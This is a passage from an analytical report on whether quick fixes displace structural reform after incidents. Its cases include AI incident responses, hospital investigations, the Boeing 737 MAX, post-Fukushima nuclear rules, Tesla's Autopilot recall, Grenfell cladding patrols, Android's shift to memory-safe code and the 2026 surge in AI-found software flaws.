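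The news reports behind the repository are probably a bigger source of error. Reporters can easily quote a company's apology but may never hear that its engineers retrained a model or changed a review process. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate what companies do because some internal changes are never disclosed. Structural work also takes time, and the data ended only weeks after the incidents of late 2024. On the other hand, famous incidents are overrepresented, and public pressure may have led to more reform after these than after obscure ones.

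*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a similar archive, the AI Incident Database. The database's editors began tagging responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain their failures in enough detail for others to learn from them. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and most of the tagged reports contained reactions from other people or quotations that a company had given to a journalist. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and these expressed an intention to learn but gave no details of what the company would do differently.

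Both audits cover Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Richards and colleagues count the company's blog post as an official response with little substance. Xiao and colleagues count the chatbot's permanent shutdown as reform. Both descriptions are reasonable, but how strong a response appears depends a lot on whether the researcher looks at what a company said or what it did.

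### What a low share of structural change can mean

Weak responses are clearly common, both in hospitals and in the public record of AI incidents, but counting them can't show whether they displaced stronger ones. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a similar incident, after which 90 retrain their staff and 10 redesign their equipment. If retraining had not been available, the number that redesigned their equipment might have been 40, 10 or 5. Retraining would have crowded out redesign in the first case, made no difference in the second, and encouraged redesign in the third, but an audit would find the same 90 and 10 in all three.

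There is also evidence for other explanations, such as cost. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which managers struggled to endorse recommendations because they lacked the money and staff to carry them out. A hospital that can afford only a training session might otherwise have done nothing.

Another reason for weak recommendations is that investigators don't always know what caused the incident. In the same audit, 23% of investigations identified no contributing factors, and 11% identified only factors related to the people involved. Investigators rely heavily on interviews and documents, in which individual mistakes are easier to see than faults in the organisation, and they often lack training in how equipment and working conditions lead to errors. Training may help. *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (2025) reports that participants at a patient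 safety conference made better recommendations after learning to use a tool for grading them. This suggests that some investigators make weak recommendations because they don't know how to write stronger ones, though a conference exercise can't show whether a hospital would pay for the better ideas.

The people who respond to an incident may also lack the authority to change its cause. Some hospital investigators feel unable to make recommendations beyond their own health service, and a nurse can't reorganise the department that delivers the linen. A business that uses another company's language model usually can't redesign the model. Richards and colleagues found no tagged responses to incidents of that kind.

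If cost, ignorance or lack of authority is preventing structural work, withdrawing the quick fix would leave more of the original harm in place without producing more structural work.

### What happens when the workaround is harder

Researchers need to vary the availability of quick fixes to see whether those fixes displace anything. Tucker did this in a laboratory experiment with hospital nurses, published as *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*. The nurses had to administer medication without knowing that two of the supplies they needed were missing. A randomly chosen half worked near a small pharmacy that had the supplies, and the rest worked far from it. Both groups could also reach risky substitutes that hospital policy did not allow.

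Nurses who were far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement. The only planned difference was the difficulty of the workaround, so this is good evidence that an easy workaround can lead people to suggest fewer deeper fixes. This fits the residual-risk model, because a nurse who can get around a problem in two minutes has little reason to prevent the next one.

But the same nurses were less likely to stick to workarounds that policy allowed. *Fostering Organizational Learning* (Tucker, 2012), a working paper on related experiments at nursing conventions, found that the risky workarounds nurses used when their work was blocked were associated with more errors. Making the quick fix harder therefore produced more ideas but also more immediate danger.

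That drawback may be avoidable. In a second experiment in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*, nurses who faced a difficult workaround followed policy more often if they had good access to the person in charge of the supply process. The working paper also found that nurses made more suggestions when the researchers had encouraged them to see improvement as part of their daily work, which did not require removing the workaround. The chance to earn money for charity did not make nurses more likely to act.

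These experiments can't show how many of the additional ideas would have led to a change, because nobody in them had to find the money for a new supply system or persuade another department to use it.

### A comparison that would test crowding out

None of these audits compares similar incidents with and without a quick fix to see which led to more structural work later. A hospital regulator could make this comparison for serious medication errors. The quick fix might be training within 30 days of the error, and the structural work might be new packaging or prescribing software that blocks a dangerous dose.

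Simply comparing hospitals that used the package with those that did not could give the wrong answer, because well-funded hospitals may be more likely both to retrain staff and to redesign equipment. The table shows how many of 200 hypothetical hospitals went on to a redesign.

| Hospitals | Retrained staff | Did not retrain staff |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Poorly funded | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
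| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Within each funding group, hospitals that retrained their staff were 10 percentage points less likely to redesign anything. Across all hospitals, those that retrained were 8 points more likely to redesign, because most of them were well funded and well-funded hospitals redesigned more often. An audit that ignored funding would mistake crowding out for crowding in. The severity of the incident could mislead researchers in the same way, since a death puts pressure on a hospital to both retrain and redesign.

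Random assignment would solve this problem. The regulator could offer the package to half the hospitals immediately and to the rest a year later. Withholding a measure that clearly prevents deaths would be wrong, but regulators often can't reach every hospital at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide which ones go first. At the end of the year, assessors who did not know which hospitals had received the package would inspect what each had begun to change. They should look at equipment and budgets as well as recommendations, and keep following the hospitals that went first to see whether any missing work was only delayed.

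Such a trial would need roughly 200 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share that begin structural work, from 20% without the package to 10% with it. The assumed 20% is about the same as the share of Australian investigations that included a strong recommendation. The regulator could also record how much staff time the package took and how effective managers believed it to be, which would help show whether any crowding out came from a shortage of staff or from overconfidence.

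Researchers could not rely on press reports to learn what AI developers changed after an incident. They would need access to the developers' internal records, including plans that were drawn up and then shelved. They would also need to check those records at fixed intervals, perhaps six months and two years after each incident, because they could not tell from the news whether a company had quietly completed a redesign or abandoned it.

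## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power and driver assistance

When a failure kills many people, official investigators can often obtain internal records that press reports leave out. These records may show what structural work an organisation had planned when it adopted a quick fix, and whether it later dropped the plan. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners left an unusually full set of such records.

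### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and in some unusual manoeuvres they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Flight 610 that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

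On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* required airlines to revise the flight manual to include procedures for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without the pilots' command. Pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, which also disables MCAS. This response was palliative, because MCAS still depended on one sensor, and it was also interim. The FAA (2022) later wrote that it had planned a permanent directive and that, immediately after issuing this one, it had told Boeing to change the software.

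The FAA had some reason to think the procedure would work. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had switched off the motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could do the same, though one crew's success was weak evidence for this.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives several reasons why other crews might do worse. The directive did not mention MCAS, which the flight manual had never described. FAA officials had deleted the name from a draft of the directive because they thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so the manual could slow the diagnosis. In 2012 a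 Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having shared the test result with the FAA.

### The estimate of further crashes

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the revised manual in use. The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated in error.

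The FAA still let the aircraft fly. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the redesign could wait because pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them to do certain things. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA said that it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately, and that it had already taken interim and permanent steps.

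The estimate is less alarming over a few months than over 30 years. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years at constant risk, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 240 aircraft were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and Boeing was delivering roughly 30 a month. On those figures, the chance of another crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix, was between 2% and 3%. Whether anyone should have accepted that risk is debatable, but it explains how officials could take the forecast seriously and still think there was time for a fix.

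On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS again. According to a U.S. House of Representatives briefing document (2019), the pilots had switched off the electric trim (the motor that moves the stabiliser), as the directive's checklist required.

By the same arithmetic, the chance of a crash between the directive and March 10 was about 1%. It would have been about 10% if one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, and over 40% if half did. One crash can't show which figure was right, but together with the test pilot's experience it suggests that the FAA greatly overestimated how well its quick fix would work. In 2022 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences recommended 13 changes to how the FAA assesses risk. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate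 with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### Whether the manual revision slowed the fix

The best evidence that Boeing kept working on the software comes from before the second crash, when nobody yet had to defend the delay. In a recorded meeting on November 27, 2018, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that they were considering several changes, including one that would stop MCAS from activating repeatedly. One official expected the work to take "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing and the FAA met again in December to plan how to test the revised software.

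The work took much longer than six weeks, and the manual revision may have contributed to the delay. On February 13, 2019, an FAA manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the fix. The FAA had derived the schedule from its risk estimate, which assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. With a more pessimistic assumption, the FAA would have had grounds to demand an earlier date.

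An earlier deadline would have helped only if Boeing could have met it. The House committee reports that the FAA expected the fix by July 2019, while FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020), a summary of a government audit, gives an agreed date of April 12. Both dates fall after the Ethiopian crash. To prevent it, Boeing would have had to finish the software at least a month earlier than planned, and airlines would have needed time to install it.

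Events after the grounding suggest that Boeing could not have finished the design changes much sooner. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had done so. The manual revision no longer kept the aircraft in service, so Boeing had an enormous financial reason to finish, but the work still took another 20 months. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), published that November, replaced the manual revision with mandatory design changes.

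The final fix was also deeper than the one Boeing first proposed, which explains some of the extra time. Boeing's early work focused on when MCAS would activate and reset. Under the final design, MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The two flight computers monitor each other, and Boeing separated some of the wiring. The FAA says it widened the work after reviewing and testing Boeing's proposals. The second crash, the grounding and the public scrutiny all came at about the same time, so we cannot tell which of them produced the deeper fix.

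The manual revision therefore seems mainly to have failed to protect people in the interim. If it displaced anything, it was probably an earlier grounding. Within a week of the Lion Air crash, the FAA had decided it had to act urgently, and without a procedure to give pilots, it would have had few options besides grounding the plane. Grounding is also a palliative response, since it leaves the software unchanged, but it would have saved the 157 people on Flight 302. Counting only structural work would miss cases like this, where a weak interim measure displaces a strong one.

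### The certification law

MCAS also exposed a problem in how the FAA certifies aircraft. The FAA had approved the software without fully understanding it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, according to HSToday.

Between the two crashes, nobody at the FAA seems to have planned to reform certification. An internal review, drafted in February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with the rules. It also listed possible improvements, none of which required corrective action, and the FAA never finished it. The manual revision can't have displaced a reform that nobody had planned, although the FAA might have looked harder at its own procedures if the aircraft had been grounded.

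In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to two crashes and a grounding that had lasted more than a year and a half. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* describes the act as a set of mandatory safety reforms at the FAA. If the manual revision had prevented the second crash, it would have saved 157 lives, but Congress would have been under much less pressure to pass the law. The quick fix might then have crowded out more structural reform than it did by failing.

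### US nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in two main ways, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019). In March 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for *beyond-design-basis events*, which are more severe than those the plant was designed to withstand. Plants did this largely by acquiring portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if the built-in systems failed. The NRC also sent letters requiring plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using current information.

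The portable equipment is palliative because it limits the harm after a plant's own systems fail but does not keep the water out. The new hazard estimates could lead to structural work, such as higher flood barriers or stronger buildings. Ordering the equipment did not stop the NRC from pursuing the hazard studies at the same time. In 2014 and 2015 it ordered 33 plants to assess their earthquake risk in detail because the new hazard estimates exceeded the levels the plants were designed for. According to Power Magazine, it later gave them until December 2019 to finish.

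The dispute was over what plants would have to do with the new estimates. In March 2015 the commissioners approved a staff recommendation that plants account for the new flood estimates in their emergency strategies. NRC staff completed a draft rule in 2016 that included this requirement for both floods and earthquakes. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to approve the rule without it. They also removed requirements for drills and some training, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, although NRC guidance still covers drills. The final rule, the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), made the 2012 orders on emergency strategies and spent fuel monitoring part of the general regulations.

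The majority consisted of the chairman, Kristine Svinicki, and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright. The 2015 decision was a memorandum instructing the staff, and one of their reasons was that such memoranda should not be used to impose requirements on plants, as reported in Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Instead of imposing a general requirement, the NRC told its staff to keep using existing procedures to decide whether each plant's new hazard estimate justified changing, suspending or revoking its licence. Much of the work of recalculating the hazards was already complete.

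Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented, objecting that plants would not have to prepare for the floods and earthquakes considered possible under current science. Burns wrote that the change would significantly weaken the NRC's most enduring response to Fukushima. Baran called the outcome a "complete U-turn", as quoted in *NRC commissioners in partisan vote slash agency rulemaking*, an article by Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power.

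The NRC said it would continue to analyse whether individual plants needed further improvements, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to trust a general rule or plant-by-plant decisions. A general rule would bind every plant and be harder to abandon quietly, while plant-by-plant decisions could avoid expensive work where the new estimates made little difference to safety.

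### Whether the equipment displaced the requirement

One of the majority's reasons concerns how the NRC should create obligations, and the other relies on reviews of individual plants. Neither reason is that plants did not need to prepare for the new hazards because they already had portable equipment, which would have been direct evidence of crowding out.

The timing also counts against the idea that the equipment simply displaced the requirement. The commissioners supported the requirement in 2015, three years after ordering the equipment. If the equipment was enough to make the requirement seem unnecessary, it should have done so then. Caputo and Wright joined the commission in 2018, between the two votes, and this change in membership is a more obvious explanation for the reversal.

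Cost may also have played a part. An NRC draft of the rule's public notice attributed most of the rule's cost to addressing the new hazards. Plants had already paid for equipment under the 2012 order, so writing that order into the regulations added little expense. This may have made the hazard requirement easier to argue against than if both had been adopted together in 2012. If so, the quick fix weakened the case for the requirement by coming first, even though nobody presented it as a substitute.

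In another respect, the requirement depended on the equipment. It called for plants to consider the new hazards in their emergency strategies, for instance by making sure a larger flood would not cut off the portable pumps, but it did not directly require them to rebuild anything. Without the 2012 order, those strategies would not have existed in the same form, and the requirement would have had less to improve.

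The two measures are therefore more like complements than substitutes. Suppose the equipment would prevent 90% of the harm from floods in the old estimates but only 30% from the larger floods in the new ones. Someone relying on the first figure would expect 10% of the harm to remain, but a larger flood would leave 70%. The remaining risk would look smallest to people who had not used the new estimates, which the two sides were arguing about.

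The majority left the decision to plant-by-plant reviews, so evidence of displacement may be easier to find there than in the vote. A researcher could check how often the NRC decided against better flood protection because a plant had portable equipment, and whether it had tested that equipment against the new flood estimate. The decision could be sound if the equipment would work in the larger flood, but if nobody had checked, the NRC would have made the same mistake the FAA made when it relied on pilots' responses.

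### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, spent years investigating crashes in which drivers may not have been supervising it. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

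On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all of its US cars equipped with Autopilot, about 2.03 million vehicles. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company disputed NHTSA's findings. The remedy was a remote software update that cost very little per car and was supposed to improve the controls and make it clearer to drivers which mode the car was in.

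Whether the update was palliative depends on what caused the crashes. If drivers misunderstood the controls, clearer controls would remove the cause. If they stopped paying attention because the car usually drove well without them, more warnings would reduce the harm but leave the cause in place. A structural response might then be to make Autopilot unavailable on roads it was not designed for, or to monitor drivers in a way they couldn't easily defeat.

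Tesla presented the update as the remedy and announced no plan to replace it with a deeper fix. This makes crowding out harder to detect than in the MAX case, where a permanent fix was already under way. The recall ended the original investigation. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, a summary published on April 25, 2024, explains that Tesla filed the recall after discussions with the regulator. If NHTSA had rejected a software update, it might have pressed for more extensive changes or spent years in a legal dispute while the cars stayed as they were.

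On the same day, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had already received the update. In tests with the camera obscured, it also found no difference between updated and older cars in when the driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

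The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the tests, because no safety measure prevents every crash. Twenty would be a large improvement if similar driving had led to 40 crashes before the update, but no improvement if it had led to 20. A fair comparison would account for how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and on what kinds of road. The camera test is more informative because it isolates one way a driver could evade supervision and suggests that the update did not help prevent it.

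Tesla also released updates outside the recall that appeared to address some of the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the remedy. These later updates suggest that the first one did not stop all further work. They don't show that it encouraged that work, because Tesla updates its software regularly and might have made the same changes anyway.

By December 2026, more than two and a half years later, NHTSA appeared not to have closed the query or upgraded it to a more advanced investigation. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026. That figure measures how widely Tesla distributed the update, not whether it prevented crashes.

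NHTSA has kept investigating Tesla's other driving features in the meantime. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires supervision, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. But the query into the Autopilot recall has moved slowly, so Tesla has faced no public finding on whether its remedy was adequate, and so less pressure to replace it.

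### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, the regulator adopted or accepted a palliative measure before it knew how well the measure would work. The table compares what happened to the deeper work.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | US nuclear plants | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative measure | Revised flight manual, November 2018 | Portable equipment, ordered in March 2012 | Remote software update, December 2023 (palliative if the cause is inattention) |
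| Declared status | Interim | Became a permanent rule in 2019 | Final remedy |
| Deeper work | Redesign of MCAS, under way by late November 2018 | Preparing for new flood and earthquake estimates | No announced plan |
| What happened to it | Completed in November 2020, after a second crash | Dropped as a general requirement; reviews of individual plants continued | Further updates outside the recall; query apparently unresolved |
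| Evidence of crowding out | Little for the redesign; stronger for an earlier grounding | No direct evidence in the majority's reasons | Inconclusive |

The MAX was the only case where the regulator called its measure interim and had already decided what should replace it. That may be why the structural work is easiest to trace there, and perhaps why it continued. With only one case of each kind, though, the label could easily have made no difference. The regulators' tasks also differed, since the FAA could require Boeing to change a known piece of software, while the NRC had to decide what dozens of different plants should do about hazards that might never occur.

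The MAX and Autopilot cases also show why a regulator needs to keep testing a quick fix after adopting it. The FAA's forecast relied on an assumption about pilots that a simulator trial with ordinary airline crews could have tested in 2018. NHTSA did test the updated cars and found within five months of the recall that at least part of the remedy might not work. Testing cannot force anyone to do structural work, but it makes that work harder to postpone in the mistaken belief that the quick fix is enough.

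### The limits of case selection

These cases are well documented because something went wrong or officials disagreed in public, so they can't show how often interim measures lead to lasting reform. Suppose lasting reform promptly follows 900 of 1,000 interim measures, and ten of the other 100 end in scandal. A researcher who studies only those ten will find no prompt reform. The researcher would find the same thing if reform had promptly followed only 100 of the 1,000, as long as the scandals all came from the other 900.

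Less famous cases suggest that the Autopilot recall alone gives too bleak a picture of remote fixes. Quartz's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, after the company had fixed the problem with a remote update. In April it had closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move their cars by smartphone, also after software updates. Incidents involving that feature had caused only minor damage and no reported injuries. NHTSA said that closing that inquiry did not mean the feature was free of defects, so even these cases do not prove that the updates worked.

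A better study would start from interim measures instead of disasters. The FAA describes some of its directives as interim, so researchers could take every interim directive from a given period and record whether a permanent one followed, how long that took and whether there was another accident in the meantime. This would show how often the FAA follows through, including in the many cases that never reach the news.

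Such a count wouldn't show whether interim measures cause delay, because some permanent fixes are harder to design. Researchers could get closer by comparing directives for similar hazards and similar repairs where the FAA had made different assumptions about how well the interim measure would work. If the FAA set later deadlines when it was more confident, and manufacturers finished later, that would be evidence that confidence in a quick fix slows the permanent one. Researchers could then check accident records to see whether the confidence was justified.

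## How software's costs differ from those of buildings and machines

Tesla sent its Autopilot update to about two million cars remotely, at very little cost per car, whereas replacing dangerous cladding on a thousand tower blocks means sending builders to each one. This difference affects how long a quick fix stays cheaper than a structural one, and so how long an organisation has a financial reason to keep it.

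### A break-even point

Suppose a structural fix costs *F* once, to design it, plus *c* for each of *N* units. A palliative costs *r* per unit per year. The structural fix becomes cheaper after

(*F* + *cN*)/(*rN*)

years. As an invented example, take 1,000 buildings with *F* = £1 million, *c* = £2 million and *r* = £0.1 million. The structural fix costs £2,001 million and the palliative £100 million a year, so the break-even point is about 20 years. The design cost hardly matters here. With this many buildings, the answer is almost exactly *c*/*r*.

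Twenty years is an underestimate for an owner who has to borrow. At an interest rate of 4%, the structural fix takes about 41 years to pay for itself, and at 5% or more it never does. But the formula counts only spending. If the structural fix also prevents £0.05 million more harm per building each year than the palliative does, adding that amount to *r* in the denominator shortens the break-even time, without interest, to about 13 years.

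### Fire patrols and cladding in England

In 2017 fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Residents of such blocks are usually supposed to stay in their flats during a fire elsewhere in the building, which is dangerous if the fire can climb the outside walls. Many building managers therefore switched to evacuating everyone at once and hired a *waking watch*, a team that patrols every floor and the outside of the building day and night to raise the alarm.

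In 2020, the British housing ministry collected costs for a non-random sample of 71 buildings. MHCLG's *Building Safety Programme* reports a median of £11,361 a month and a mean of £17,897, or about £136,000 and £215,000 a year. If new cladding cost £2 million per building, as in the invented example, it would pay for itself in about 15 years at the median and nine at the mean.

A fire alarm is a much cheaper palliative than a waking watch, in which staff patrol a building around the clock. The ministry found that paying one person to patrol costs more than an average alarm system within three to seven months. Managers of one four-block London site were quoted £96,000 for a wired alarm system, and all three quotes they had for a watch exceeded that within six weeks. The London Assembly counted 590 London buildings that needed a watch, at a combined £16,000 an hour, or £140 million a year.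 The government expected £30 million to pay for alarms in 300 to 460 buildings, or about £65,000 to £100,000 each. At those prices, alarms for all 590 would have paid for themselves in three to five months, or somewhat longer if some buildings still needed trained staff on site.

Many buildings kept their patrols anyway. One likely reason is that leaseholders, who own the flats but not the building, often paid for the patrols, while the owner or managing agent decided whether to replace them. Leaseholders still can't apply for government alarm funding themselves, according to Homes England's *Interim Measures Alarm Fund (IMAF)*.

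An alarm also weakens the financial case for new cladding. If a building relies on patrols, replacing its cladding saves the £136,000 a year they cost. Once the building has an alarm instead, replacement saves only the cost of maintaining the alarm and may never pay for itself. The argument for new cladding then depends entirely on the harm a fire could still do, because an alarm gives people time to leave but doesn't stop the walls from burning.

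The government has tried to distinguish funding alarms from removing cladding. *New £30 million Waking Watch Relief Fund announced* (2020) covers both the first alarm fund and longer deadlines for the government's £1 billion fund to remove unsafe cladding. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said that the alarm fund was not a substitute for removing cladding, for which it was providing £5 billion.

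The alarms do not appear to have taken much money from that work. The government provided £27 million in 2022, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It later raised another fund to more than £41 million (Inside Housing, *Government extends waking watch replacement fund with additional £21m*) and provided a further £62.7 million in 2026 (Edwin Coe, *Government launches new Interim Measures Alarm Fund*). With the original £30 million, the total is about £161 million, or 3% of the £5 billion.

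Structural work also went ahead while the patrols continued. The government expected that, by the end of 2020, about 95% of buildings with the type of cladding used at Grenfell would have had it replaced or have workers on site. Other buildings have waited much longer. In 2023 the government complained that waking watches remained "in too many buildings and for too long", and in 2026 it was still funding alarms for buildings awaiting repairs. An interim measure can therefore last for years, but these dates don't show whether, without it, owners would have replaced the cladding sooner or residents would have had to move out.

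The government also banned combustible materials in the outer walls of residential buildings 18 metres or taller, according to MHCLG. For a building still being designed, *c* is only the difference in price between two kinds of wall. But the ban does not make existing towers safer, and their cladding does not become less flammable with age.

### What cheap copying changes

Once a programmer has written a better version of a program, copying it to another million computers costs almost nothing. In the formula, *c* is close to zero, which seems to give structural fixes a large advantage over palliative ones. But copying a patch costs almost nothing too. The cost of patching depends mainly on how many patches a program needs and what it costs to produce each one. If a rewrite would make the patches unnecessary, it pays for itself after

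*F*/(*pk*)

years, where *p* is the number of patches a year and *k* is the cost of each. The table works this out for several cases, all with invented numbers.

| Situation | Cost of rewrite | Patches a year | Cost per patch | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few known flaws | £20 million | 40 | £50,000 | 10 years |
| AI finds ten times as many | £20 million | 400 | £50,000 | 1 year |
| AI also makes patches ten times cheaper | £20 million | 400 | £5,000 | 10 years |
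| AI makes only the writing of patches cheaper | £20 million | 400 | £41,000 | 1.2 years |
| AI makes both patches and the rewrite ten times cheaper | £2 million | 400 | £5,000 | 1 year |

The fourth row assumes that writing the code costs £10,000 per patch, and that checking the report, testing the patch and releasing it cost the other £40,000. Making the code ten times cheaper to write then saves only £9,000 per patch. AI could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for structural work, depending on which tasks it makes cheaper. If the rewrite prevents only half of the patches, every payback time in the table doubles.

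### Memory safety in Android

Google's Android operating system is a real-world test case. Much of it is written in C and C++, programming languages that require programmers to manage memory themselves. A mistake can let attackers read or overwrite data they should not be able to access. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these mistakes.

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

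A share can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, for which Google had projected 36. Together with the shares, these figures imply that other flaws rose from roughly 70 to roughly 110, while the total fell by about half.

The decline is surprising because most of Android's code was still unsafe in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. The number of flaws left in a piece of code falls exponentially as it ages, in proportion to

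*e*^(−*t*/*λ*)

where *t* is the code's age and *λ* is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google's simulation uses a lifetime of 2.5 years. If programmers stopped adding flaws to a program that had 1,000, about 135 would remain after five years and 18 after ten. Old code gets safer in a way that old cladding does not.

This happens only because people keep finding and fixing the flaws. Patching therefore complements the new languages, since patches remove old flaws while Rust prevents new ones. Android never needed a rewrite like the £20 million one in the invented example, because its programmers were going to write new code anyway.

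The new code may even be cheaper to produce. Vander Stoep reports that programmers roll back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that reviewing Rust changes takes about 25% less time. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. But Google did not assign the language at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for parts of Android that were easier to get right.

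Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if it contained ten more undiscovered flaws, the rate would be 2.2 per million lines, less than 1/450 of the rate for C and C++.

A palliative measure had made that one flaw harmless. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to other programs, puts protected areas around large blocks, and these would have turned an attack into a crash. They also helped Google's engineers identify the flaw, although a gap in crash reporting slowed the engineers down. Google released a fix before the flaw reached the public.

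Google has continued to add Rust one component at a time. In April 2026 it announced a Rust component in the modem of its Pixel 10 phones, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. The component reads responses from the internet's address system. The modem's other software includes tens of megabytes of C and C++ code, so Google chose one exposed part instead of waiting until it could replace everything.

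Google says it changed strategy because memory-safety flaws were becoming more costly and complex to deal with. By this account, the expense of a palliative gave the company a reason to invest in a structural fix. This is one company's explanation of its own decision, but it fits the break-even model and suggests that cheaper patching could have delayed the change.

### The surge of AI-found flaws in 2026

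In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of known flaws. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities usually receive an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. By November 13 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, while another tracker had counted 48,150 for all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI. In June, an international association of security teams had forecast about 66,000 for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

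Large companies patched flaws at a similar pace. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, and an update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google found 401 of the Chrome flaws itself. These companies employ the people who fix the code and decide when to release it.

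Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, had much more trouble. They often depend on a few volunteers. In April the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses the company's models to find flaws in important software. The table compares its public record in May and November. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

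| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
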